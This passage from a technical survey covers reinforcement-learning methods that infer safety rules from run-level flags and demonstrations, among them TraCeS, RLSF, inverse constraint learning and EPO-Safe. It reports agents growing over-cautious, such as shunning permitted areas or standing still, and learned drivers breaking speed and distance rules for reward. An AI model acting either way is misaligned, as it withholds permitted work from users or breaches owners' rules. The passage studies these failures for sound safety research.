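The credit $c_t$ is the probability that the run is still acceptable after step $t$, divided by the same probability before it. If a run's three steps have credits 0.98, 0.30 and 0.99, that probability is 0.98 after the first step, 0.294 after the second and 0.291 after the third, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the drop. The third step's credit is close to 1, even though the run has probably broken the rule by then, because that step barely changes the probability.

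A small neural network computes the credits. It reads the steps in order and keeps a summary of what has happened, so the same act can get different credits at different points in the run. If the owner tolerates a few knocks against the furniture, the first knock might get 0.99 and the tenth 0.30.

The training loss is binary cross-entropy. If $p$ is the product of the credits, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the labeller accepts the run and $-\ln(1-p)$ when the labeller rejects it. For the run above, the loss is 1.23 if the labeller accepts it and 0.34 if the labeller rejects it. Training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all labelled runs.

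The credits 0.30, 0.98 and 0.99 have the same product in any order, and therefore the same loss, so the network has to learn from other runs which step gets which credit. If steps like the first and third also occur in accepted runs, lowering their credits would raise the loss on those runs, so lowering the second step's credit gives a smaller total loss. Other runs can't help distinguish steps that always occur together. If the robot beeps every time it drives onto the rug, the verdicts are equally consistent with an objection to the beep and an objection to the rug.

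Low and colleagues therefore treat the credits as useful surrogates for controlling the agent, and don't claim to recover the true cost. In their simulations, each step has a true cost of 0 or 1, and a run breaks the rule when its total exceeds 25. The true cost is the same for all 26 offending steps needed to break the rule, while the cost that TraCeS infers tends to peak around the step that crosses the limit. The inferred cost is good enough for predicting whether a run will be flagged, but less useful for finding out what the owner dislikes.

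### Copying the verdict to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents an earlier, cruder method for handling run-level labels, called RLSF ("reinforcement learning from safety feedback"). RLSF assumes that every step is either safe or unsafe and that the agent knows the limit on the total cost. The labeller rejects a run, or a segment of one, if it contains any unsafe step.

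RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier judges a step unsafe if steps like it occur more often in rejected segments than in accepted ones. RLSF could instead multiply the steps' probabilities of being safe, much as TraCeS multiplies credits, but for 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues trained a network on such products, the training signal either exploded or vanished. TraCeS reduces this problem by never letting a credit fall below about 0.0009 and by using labels at checkpoints.

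If the labels are reliable, RLSF never marks an unsafe step as safe, because unsafe steps don't occur in accepted segments, but it can mark safe steps as unsafe. Suppose the robot crosses the hall in each of 100 runs, and in 60 of them it knocks over a vase in another room. The hall appears in 60 rejected runs and 40 accepted ones, so RLSF treats it as forbidden. TraCeS can give the collision a low credit and leave the hall's credit near 1.

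This kind of over-caution tends to last, as in apple tasting, because a robot that avoids the hall never learns that it is allowed there. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason their agent became too cautious when it kept only recent feedback.

To save labels, RLSF requests them only for runs that contain enough situations unlike those in earlier labelled runs. It requests fewer as the agent settles into a routine. On the seven tasks with one label per run, it requested labels for between 647 and 4,170 runs on average, while the two baseline methods received a label for every run, on the order of 10,000. In one of these tasks, a robot circles between two boundaries. RLSF's final policy was out of bounds on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11% and 35% for the baselines. RLSF's rate still amounts to nine or ten unsafe steps in a run of 500, where the rule allowed none.

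RLSF had to give up run-level labels on tasks where the robot moves among small obstacles. Contact with an obstacle lasts only a few steps of a 1,000-step run, but it gets the whole run rejected, which counts against hundreds of harmless steps. Accepted runs could show that those steps are harmless, but an agent that often hits obstacles produces hardly any. If it hits something on 1% of its steps, at random, almost no 1,000-step run is free of contact, while about 60% of 50-step segments are.

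Chirra and colleagues went further and used single-step segments. They did the same for three driving tasks, because a beginner drives so badly that the labeller would have to reject every long segment. On one of the obstacle tasks, a script labelled all 1,000 steps in each of 7,892 runs for RLSF, about 7.9 million labels in total. A person labelling one step per second would need three months without a break.

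### Training a policy on the credits

TraCeS looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping at least 90% of its runs acceptable. Standard algorithms for constrained problems need costs that add up over a run, and credits multiply, so TraCeS takes logarithms. It charges each step $-\ln c_t$ and requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\ln c_t\Big]\le -\ln 0.9\approx 0.105.$$

The three-step run above costs $0.02+1.20+0.01=1.23$, nearly twelve times the limit.

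This version of the requirement is stricter than the original, because the average of a set of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the network gives every acceptable run a probability of 1 and every other run a probability of 0.01. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of its runs comfortably meets the 90% target, but its average cost is $0.05\times4.6=0.23$, more than twice the limit. Ignoring discounting, it could break the rule in at most 2.3% of its runs and stay within the limit. The lower the probability the network gives to unacceptable runs, the smaller this percentage becomes.

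In each round, the agent carries out some runs, the labeller judges a selection of them, the network trains on old and new labels together, and the policy then trains on the updated costs. For each step, the network estimates a typical cost and a spread of possible costs. To limit the labelling needed, TraCeS selects the runs whose total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. A run with an estimated cost of 0.5, give or take 0.4, takes priority over one with an estimated cost of 5, give or take 1.

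Low and colleagues compared this rule with a random choice of runs on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled runs for each. TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks with its own rule and on ten with random choice. Both methods save only the labeller's time, because the agent has already carried out every run it might ask about, and any harm in those runs has been done.

### Tests on 12 simulated tasks

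The tasks come from standard collections. Four give a simulated walking or running robot a speed limit, four have a robot circle between boundaries, and four have one run down an avenue without crossing the edges. A program labelled the runs using the cost and the limit of 25, both of which were hidden from TraCeS.

Low and colleagues mainly compare TraCeS with RLSF, which is given the limit, and with a simpler network that estimates the cost and the limit separately. The simpler network's estimates are ambiguous because verdicts can't determine the cost and the limit separately. They also ran two algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID, that are given both the true cost and the limit. RLSF's software supports only eight of the tasks.

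| Method | What it knows | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Labelled runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | neither cost nor limit | 12 of 12 | 2,627–8,832 |
| Separate cost and limit | neither cost nor limit | 5 of 12 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| RLSF | limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244–15,227 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | cost and limit | 7 of 12 | none |
| CPPO-PID | cost and limit | 11 of 12 | none |

PPO-Lagrangian did worse than TraCeS even though it knew the rule. It tends to oscillate around the limit, which it exceeded by at most a third. TraCeS's compliance often came with lower reward. On the four-legged "Ant" task, its reward was about 13% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's.

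TraCeS and RLSF are closer than they appear in the table. On Ant, TraCeS earned 30% more reward than RLSF with about half as many labelled runs. On the two-legged Walker2d task, RLSF earned 27% more reward than TraCeS and had an average cost of 0.3 to TraCeS's 24.1, but it used more than two and a half times as many labelled runs.

These averages don't show whether TraCeS met its own target. A policy with an average cost of 24 could exceed 25 on well over a tenth of its runs. Low and colleagues don't report what share of final runs broke the rule on these tasks, or how many labelled runs the program rejected.

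The count of labelled runs also understates how much feedback the network received. In the main tests, each labelled run came with a verdict every 20 steps (50 verdicts for a run of 1,000 steps), or every five steps on the avenue tasks. The count also excludes an existing set of labelled runs that the network had already trained on. TraCeS still stayed within the limit on all four tasks where Low and colleagues left out this earlier training.

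The checkpoints mattered more. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with a single label at the end of each run on four tasks, using 5,000 labelled runs for each. The average cost stayed within the limit on Ant and on an avenue task with a car. It was slightly over the limit on another avenue task, at 26.6, and reached 50.8 on the "HalfCheetah" running task, with large differences between repetitions. So TraCeS works on some tasks but not others when it gets only one label for a whole run.

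A single verdict also doesn't determine which step is to blame. If a robot that drives onto the polished slope always ends up at the bottom of the stairs, a verdict at the end of the run is equally consistent with low credit for entering the slope and low credit for the fall. If a checkpoint between the two shows that the run is still acceptable, the low credit must go to the fall. The policy's training then has to carry the penalty back to the earlier choice, much as barrier learning does with a timed flag.

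### Mistaken labels and human labellers

Low and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the labels on four tasks, each with 1,000 labelled runs. They conclude that TraCeS is robust to moderate noise, but the results for average cost are more mixed.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
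| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Three of the tasks held up well with up to 10% of labels wrong, but Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, went over the limit of 25 with 5% wrong. Rewards also fell, and on AntRun the reward was 37% lower with 20% of labels wrong than with none. Low and colleagues attribute this to caution, because noisy labels make the network's predictions vary more, which widens the gap between the strict requirement and the original one.

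In a small study with a human labeller, the HalfCheetah robot had to stay upright for 150 steps. In each of three repetitions of the training, the labeller watched 100 runs and rejected those in which the robot fell. Afterwards the labeller judged ten new runs from each repetition without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and ten with the network that estimates cost and limit separately. The difference of five runs between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance. This is also the only test that reports the share of acceptable runs directly, and the 67% for TraCeS is well below 90%. A hundred labels from one person may be too few.

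### When the form of the rule is known

An agent needs far fewer labels if the designer can write down the whole rule except its numbers. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) uses templates in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. One template requires a robot's speed never to exceed an unknown limit $u$. Another requires its position to stay between an unknown left boundary and an unknown right one. A third keeps it out of eight round hazards whose centres are unknown, which leaves 16 coordinates to learn.

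Their learner starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs and searches for the numbers that best separate the two groups. It trains a policy under the resulting rule, gets labels for 50 runs of that policy, adds those runs to the collection and repeats the search. It stops when the share of safe runs reaches a threshold, which was 90% for the first two templates and 75% for the hazards. A program stood in for the human expert in these tests too.

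| Template | Unknown numbers | Labelled runs, about | Unsafe steps per run with the learned rule | With the true rule | With no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1 | 320 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 958 |
| Two boundaries | 2 | 470 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 390 |
| Eight hazards | 16 | 870 | 24.3 | 4.9 | 49 |

A template removes most of the credit assignment problem. Under a speed limit, a labeller rejects a run exactly when its fastest step was too fast, so labelling the run amounts to labelling one known step. The two boundaries are almost as simple, because a run that crosses one doesn't create confusion about the other. But with eight hazards, a rejected run may have passed close to several, and the labels don't show which one it entered.

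The learned values were near the true ones but erred in both directions. The learner put the speed limit at 3.35 instead of 3.21, which is slightly too permissive. It placed the boundaries at −0.93 and 1.06 instead of −1.20 and 1.00, so it was too cautious on the left and too permissive on the right. The excess caution is harder to correct, as it was with the hall. The learner also placed one hazard about 0.6 units from its true position, although the hazard's radius is only 0.4.

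Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The method also depends on the template being right, just as SABRE depends on the true rule being among its candidates.

### Ten thousand practice runs

The number of labels is a poor guide to the number of violations, which depends on how many runs the agent carries out. Dividing the training steps in the main TraCeS tests by the length of a full run gives 10,000 runs on eight of the tasks and 20,000 on the other four. An agent that met the 90% target throughout training could still break the rule in 1,000 runs out of 10,000. Low and colleagues warn that the agent will probably do worse early on, before the network and the policy have settled. Even a fraction of that many violations would be unacceptable to an owner if each one meant a robot falling down the stairs.

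Low and colleagues suggest collecting labels before deployment in a simulator, where falls do no harm. They also suggest labelling real failures after they happen and using them to refine the agent gradually. With either option, the agent no longer learns the rule by breaking it at full scale in the owner's house. However, simulated runs only get the right labels if someone can judge them as they would judge real ones, which is easy for a fall but harder for a rule about what annoys the owner.

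Another option is to learn from recorded runs. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use a fixed log in which a safety monitor stopped each unsafe run at its first violation. They train a network to predict, from the steps so far, whether the run will be unsafe, and set each step's cost to the change in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and the monitor then stops the run, the three steps cost 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, with the last figure corrected to bring the total to 1. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, with 5,000 recorded runs each, this cut the rate of violations roughly fivefold. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) also work from a fixed record, but they train the policy on safe/unsafe labels and on judgements of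 which of two segments is better, without estimating a cost.

Learning from a log adds no violations during training, but violations did occur when the log was collected. Gelo and colleagues' logs came largely from agents that were trained only for reward and collided often. Their network also picks up whatever tends to come before a stop, whether or not it causes the violation, and the agent can't try a doubtful step to find out. Gelo and colleagues expect the agent to become over-cautious if most of the recorded runs are unsafe.

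## Inferring the rule from those who obey it: inverse constraint learning

A monitor can only stop a run that has already gone wrong. A record of someone who obeys the rule can show where the boundary lies, even though it contains no violations. Suppose a housekeeper who knows the owner's rules carries laundry from the bedroom to the kitchen every day. The short route goes through the study and the long one through the hall. If the housekeeper always takes the long route, the robot can suspect that the study is forbidden.

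*Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from *demonstrations*, which are recorded trajectories of someone the learner assumes is obeying it. The name follows inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. In most versions, the learner already knows what the demonstrator wants and looks for rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator passed up.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. In the agent's simulator, the lower bridge is the quickest way to the goal. In the real world, there is a lion on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The agent has never encountered a lion, but it can infer from the expert's detour that it should stay off the lower bridge.

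### How much a detour proves

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this inference into a calculation. They assume that an agent with no hidden constraint follows a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the trajectory's reward, $\beta$ measures how consistently the agent pursues reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

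Suppose the formula predicts that a housekeeper free to choose would take the short route 80% of the time. Three long trips in a row would have a probability of $0.2^3=0.008$. If the study is forbidden, the long route is the only route and the same three trips have a probability of 1. The demonstrations therefore favour the constraint by 125 to 1. A robot that initially gave the constraint a 1% chance should now give it about 56%.

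The strength of this evidence depends on how tempting the avoided route is.

| Free agents that would take the route | Odds for a constraint after three demonstrations without it | Demonstrations needed for 125 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000,000 to 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 125 to 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 1.4 to 1 | 46 |
| 1% | 1.03 to 1 | 481 |

If hardly anyone would want to go somewhere, its absence from the demonstrations is almost no evidence about whether it is forbidden. The calculation also treats each trip as a fresh choice. If the housekeeper picked a route on the first day and has followed it out of habit ever since, three trips provide only as much evidence as one, which is 5 to 1.

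### Finding the most likely constraint

For $N$ demonstrations and a constraint $C$ that forbids none of them, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}.$$

$Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$ over the trajectories that $C$ permits. The product of $e^{\beta R(\xi)}$ over the demonstrations is the same for every constraint that permits them all, so the most likely of these constraints is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. It rules out as much high-reward behaviour as possible without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

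Taken literally, this recipe forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. Suppose there is a table in the hall, and a housekeeper with no rules to follow would take the study 80% of the time, pass the table on the left 10% of the time, and pass it on the right 10% of the time. The housekeeper we observe passes on the left all three times. If only the study is forbidden, the probability of these three choices is $0.5^3$, or 0.125. If the right side of the table is forbidden too, it is 1. The broader rule makes the demonstrations eight times as likely, even though someone picking sides at random would choose the same side all three times in one case out of four.

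Scobee and Sastry limit this by adding small constraints one at a time.

1. Calculate how likely a free agent would be to enter each place, take each act or trigger each feature at least once.
2. Set aside every candidate that a demonstration contradicts.
3. Of the rest, forbid the one that a free agent would be most likely to enter, take or trigger.
4. Recalculate with that constraint in place, and repeat until the fit to the demonstrations improves by less than a chosen threshold.

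After any number of rounds, the constraints found this way rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. The threshold for when to stop adding constraints matters more. Fit is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and the demonstrated behaviour. In the laundry example, forbidding the study reduces the divergence from 2.30 to 0.69, and forbidding the right side of the table reduces it to zero. With the paper's preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would add both constraints. The second would be a mistake, which the algorithm would avoid only if a demonstration included a trip past the right side of the table.

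*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each added constraint. Forbidding the study raises the log-likelihood by 4.8 and forbidding the right side raises it by 2.1, so a penalty of 3 keeps the first constraint and rejects the second. That penalty would also reject a real constraint on a place people are only mildly tempted to enter.

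Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. It found constraints on places, actions and features, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which nobody heading for the bottom right would do anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the constraints it found were false.

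They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned what the volunteers wanted from recordings of people crossing the empty space. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and also marked three empty squares.

Every demonstration has to be free of violations. If the housekeeper walks through the study even once, the likelihood of the true rule drops to zero, and the algorithm infers a weaker one.

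### A neural network in place of a list

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when the situation is a list of 113 numbers, as it is for the simulated four-legged robot that Anwar and colleagues use. They train a network $\zeta_\theta$ that gives each pair of a situation and an act a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of its steps' scores. The network's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

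$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where the $\tau_i$ are demonstrations and the $\hat\tau_j$ are runs by an agent that maximises reward under the current constraint. The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the scores of what the agent does. The agent then retrains under the new scores and the cycle repeats. When the agent behaves like the demonstrators, the two terms cancel. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1, to keep the constraint small.

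The agent has to try the tempting behaviour before the network can learn to forbid it. It does so only in a simulator that leaves out the real danger, so no harm results. Without a simulator, inverse constraint learning of this kind would lose its main advantage over learning from flags.

In the main tests, two simulated robots find it easier to run backwards, but the hidden rule forbids going back beyond a certain line. Anwar and colleagues' method matched the experts' reward, and so did a variant of a standard imitation method. They then transferred the learned constraints to two other robots, one of them a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. The constraints from their method still allowed expert-level performance. The imitation method's constraints led to no violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rule, even though a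 violation ended the run.

### Rules and preferences

The housekeeper may avoid the study only because it smells of paint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms therefore generally assume that the learner knows the rewards, and look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour the rewards don't. If the assumed reward leaves out the smell, the robot mistakes the housekeeper's preference for a rule against entering the study and becomes over-cautious.

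The opposite mistake is to treat every rule as a mere dislike. A robot that does this will break a rule once the reward is high enough. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in simulated driving by inferring only rewards. The resulting drivers usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when obeying them would have lowered the reward. They broke the rules much more often when moved to a new task, probably because the learned penalties were no longer the right size.

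Some constraints can't be written as a penalty. Suppose the owner allows the noisy turbo mode on at most half of all days, and the housekeeper uses it on exactly half. For this to be optimal, the reward must be the same for turbo days and quiet days. But then using turbo every day earns just as much, so the reward doesn't keep the robot within the limit.

Comparing several demonstrators can help distinguish rules from personal preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrators by their behaviour, learns separate preferences for each group, and looks for constraints that all groups share. If one housekeeper always hurries and another likes quiet rooms, yet both avoid the study, a rule against entering it becomes more plausible, although a shared dislike of the study would look the same.

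If the owner reliably objects to violations, the robot can settle the question with a single flag by driving through the study once. A "no" means there is a rule, and silence means the housekeeper just prefers the hall. The test causes at most one violation, and the demonstrations already identify where to run it.

Demonstrations also make a flag on a whole run more informative. Suppose the robot passes through 20 places on an afternoon that ends with a "no", and exactly one of them is forbidden. Finding it by repeatedly halving the list of candidates could take five more runs. If the housekeeper's demonstrations cover 17 of the 20, only three candidates remain, and two more runs are enough.

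Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply the same logic without real flags. They generate trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations and treat each as unsafe. Then they solve for a forbidden region consistent with both these trajectories and the safe demonstrations. The accuracy of these inferred flags depends on how well they know the reward, whereas the owner's "no" doesn't depend on what the housekeeper likes.

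### Demonstrations of several tasks

Different errands can also narrow down the rule without any violations. If the owner sends the housekeeper to fetch a book from the study and the housekeeper goes in, the study can't be forbidden. If another errand takes the housekeeper past the right side of the hall table, that side is permitted too.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build on this idea with a method that assumes the reward for each task is known and all tasks share one constraint. In each round, the learner finds, for each task, a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. It then picks the constraint that best separates the behavior of all these policies from that of the demonstrators.

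They tested it on a maze with walls that the simulated robot could walk through for a penalty. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different starting points and goals. A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the learner never touched the real walls.

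Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. Kim and colleagues show that it can take as many different expert policies as there are situation-act pairs. Each expert must be optimal and give up some reward because of the constraint. For a table with 28,000 entries, like the one in the barrier-learning experiment, that would mean 28,000 experts.

A robot rarely needs to know the rule everywhere, though. If new tasks resemble the old ones, the learned constraint only has to work well on average. The number of tasks needed to learn such a constraint grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it quadruples when the tolerated error is halved. The guarantee does not cover an unusual errand to a part of the house where the housekeeper has never had a reason to go.

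### A safe set without known rewards

Lindner and colleagues infer the rules without needing to know what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose one housekeeper's afternoons average 40 minutes of vacuum noise and two trips across the rug, while another's average 10 minutes and ten trips. The owner accepts both. If every rule limits a weighted sum of these averages, the owner must also accept any mix of the two, such as 25 minutes and six trips.

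In general, let $f(\pi)$ be the list of average features under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ be the demonstrated policies. The safe set contains every policy with

$$f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i=1.$$

If each demonstration keeps a weighted sum below its limit, so does every mixture of the demonstrations. The demonstrators must be safe, but they don't have to perform the task well. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of policies is certain to be safe, because for any policy that isn't one of these mixtures, some set of rules allows all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

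This makes the method cautious. It doesn't permit 10 minutes of noise and two trips across the rug, although that seems milder than either housekeeper's routine. The robot can't rule out that the owner also requires a minimum amount of cleaning.

The safe set grows with more varied demonstrations. If the demonstrators are optimal for different rewards, the robot eventually loses nothing by staying inside it, but this can take many demonstrations. If the true safe set has 100 corners, for example, the bound guarantees zero loss with 95% probability only after about 15,200 demonstrations.

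The simulated driving test needed far fewer demonstrations, about 200, for the car to drive safely and earn a high reward. The car learned from left and right turns at a junction and then had to go straight across. When the software found no policy inside the safe set, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned nothing. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour can do very badly on a new task. The straight crossing shows that such a learner can also do well, at least when the features describe the new task well.

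### Forbidden states and doomed states

Suppose the owner forbids only falling down the stairs. The polished slope above the stairs is not forbidden, but anyone with a heavy vacuum cleaner who steps onto it will slide and fall. A careful demonstrator therefore stays off the slope, and a learner concludes that the slope is forbidden.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens in general. A *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including failure itself. The slope and the foot of the stairs both belong to it. A demonstrator who avoids failure must avoid all of these states, so "don't fall" and "don't enter a state that makes a fall unavoidable" produce exactly the same behaviour, and the two rules can't be distinguished from any number of safe demonstrations.

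The paper's main theorem assumes that the demonstrators sometimes visit every state from which they can stay safe, and that a perfect learner compares their visits with those of an unconstrained agent. Under these assumptions, the learned constraint is exactly the set of doomed states. Real demonstrations leave gaps, so a real learner may also forbid some harmless states.

Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars driving round a circular obstacle, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each car and compared the learned constraints with doomed states that they had calculated separately. For both cars, the learned constraints looked similar to the doomed states. The agile car's doomed states covered an area barely larger than the obstacle, because it could swerve at the last moment, while the clumsier car's extended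 well beyond it. Earlier research had mostly used agile robots, so the learner appeared to have recovered the true rule.

On the same robot body, the larger set does no harm and can speed up learning, since the robot has to avoid states that inevitably lead to a violation anyway. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the multi-task method to train a control barrier function, a standard tool for keeping a machine within states from which it can stay safe.

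The constraint causes problems when a different robot uses it. A light robot with good brakes could clean the slope safely, but it will never go there if it uses a heavy robot's constraint. If the heavy robot is doomed in every state the light robot could use, the light robot may have no permitted policy at all.

Transfer in the other direction works better. A heavy robot given the light robot's constraint learns only that it must not fall. If it plans more than one step ahead, it can work out from its own weight and brakes that it should stay off the slope.

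Qadri and colleagues also expect over-caution when a constraint is transferred from a moderately agile robot to a clumsier one, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. Every state that is doomed for the first robot is also doomed for the second, so forbidding those states rules out none of the clumsier robot's safe routes.

To fix this, they suggest collecting demonstrations from several bodies, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only what all the constraints forbid. If the light robot crosses the slope, the slope itself can't be forbidden. Another option is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the body. Anwar and colleagues did this for one of their transfers, to a robot that shared almost nothing with the original except a position. They retrained the constraint on position alone, so it can't forbid going too fast to stop.

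### Asking for the right demonstrations

A robot soon learns all it can from watching a housekeeper carry laundry along the same route every day. In SABRE, the learner requests verdicts on single acts, but a learner can also request a demonstration, such as "Please show me how you would get from the bookcase to the window."

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents GP-ACL, an algorithm that chooses such start and end points. It assumes that each demonstrator's route is the shortest of the permitted routes near it. Such a route presses against an obstacle like a string pulled tight round a corner, and each point of contact shows where the boundary is and which way it faces.

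The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to these points, a statistical model that estimates the boundary and the uncertainty of that estimate. The algorithm then draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. For each of these points, it requests two demonstrations, one suited to a boundary that bulges outwards there and one to a boundary that curves inwards. The experiments normally use two such rounds to expand the initial collection.

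Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with random start and end points. The numbers below show how many test points each method misjudged, converted from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Simulated task | Test points | Misjudged with GP-ACL | Misjudged with random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle shape | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Wheeled robot, second shape | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Wheeled robot, third shape | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
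| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 27,000 | 219 | 1,558 |

Most of the extra errors with random requests lay near the boundary, where errors matter most. The method also did better on a real robot arm with seven joints. In the simulations, a program computed each demonstration, so every route was as short as the algorithm assumed. But a housekeeper who walks farther around the bookcase than necessary would lead the algorithm to overestimate its size.

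A requested demonstration can start in a forbidden place, because GP-ACL accepts some starting points with a 30% estimated chance of being permitted. A human demonstrator would have to refuse such a request, and the refusal would then serve as a label.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives two algorithms that choose where to gather data about the environment, with upper bounds on the number of samples they need. One focuses on reducing the error in the estimated costs, and the other restricts which policies the learner explores with.

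### Good and bad examples in text

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) extends the approach to agents that read and write text. It adds negative demonstrations, such as a conversation in which a chatbot insults the user. These remove some of the ambiguity left by good examples alone, but someone has to commit the violations or write examples of them.

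The experiment is much simpler than a conversation. An agent crosses a grid of 25 rooms, reads messages such as "You are in room (1, 2)", and chooses a direction. One room is dangerous, and a second becomes dangerous partway through training. The learned constraint is a table of estimated violation probabilities for each room and direction. As in RLSF, every step in a run gets that run's label, so some harmless moves ended up with a slightly raised probability of violation.

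Chua and colleagues ran ten trials with a simple agent and ten with DistilBERT, a small language model. Success meant reaching the goal within 50 steps without entering a dangerous room.

| Agent and constraint | Success before the change | Violations per run before | Success after the change | Violations per run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, learned | 21% | 0.83 | 23% | 1.52 |
| Simple, written by hand | 21% | 1.10 | 21% | 1.86 |
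| Simple, none | 16% | 1.76 | 19% | 2.59 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| DistilBERT, written by hand | 90% | 0.08 | 90% | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, none | 30% | 1.34 | 29% | 2.18 |

The learned constraint roughly halved the simple agent's violations before the change and cut them by about 40% afterwards. With DistilBERT, the learned constraint eliminated violations, but the agent reached the goal in only a fifth of its runs. With the handwritten constraint, the agent reached the goal in nine-tenths of its runs, but committed about one violation every 12 runs before the change and fewer afterwards. An agent that stays in the first room also has no violations, so the learned constraint may have prevented them more by making the agent overcautious than by identifying where the danger lies.

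## A language agent with one-bit danger warnings: EPO-Safe

Chua and colleagues' agents stored what they learned as a table of probabilities, but a large language model can write the rule down in words. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) presents EPO-Safe ("experiential prompt optimization for safe agents"), in which a language model plans its actions, receives one-bit warnings and writes itself a list of at most ten rules. The model is frozen (its weights never change), and it remembers only this list from one call to the next.

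### Learning where to push a box

One of the tasks is a puzzle on a small grid. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. A box stands directly below its starting square. If the agent walks straight down, it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently stuck, and reaches the goal in five steps for a visible reward of 45. A hidden score deducts another 10 points for the stuck box, leaving 35. If the agent goes round and pushes the box sideways, it needs seven steps, and the visible reward and hidden score are both 43. The agent never sees the hidden score and learns only that a particular step was dangerous.

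The list starts with a single instruction, to navigate to the target efficiently. Each round then has four stages.

1. The model reads the list and a description of the grid, then writes out a complete plan. In the grid tasks it does this three times.
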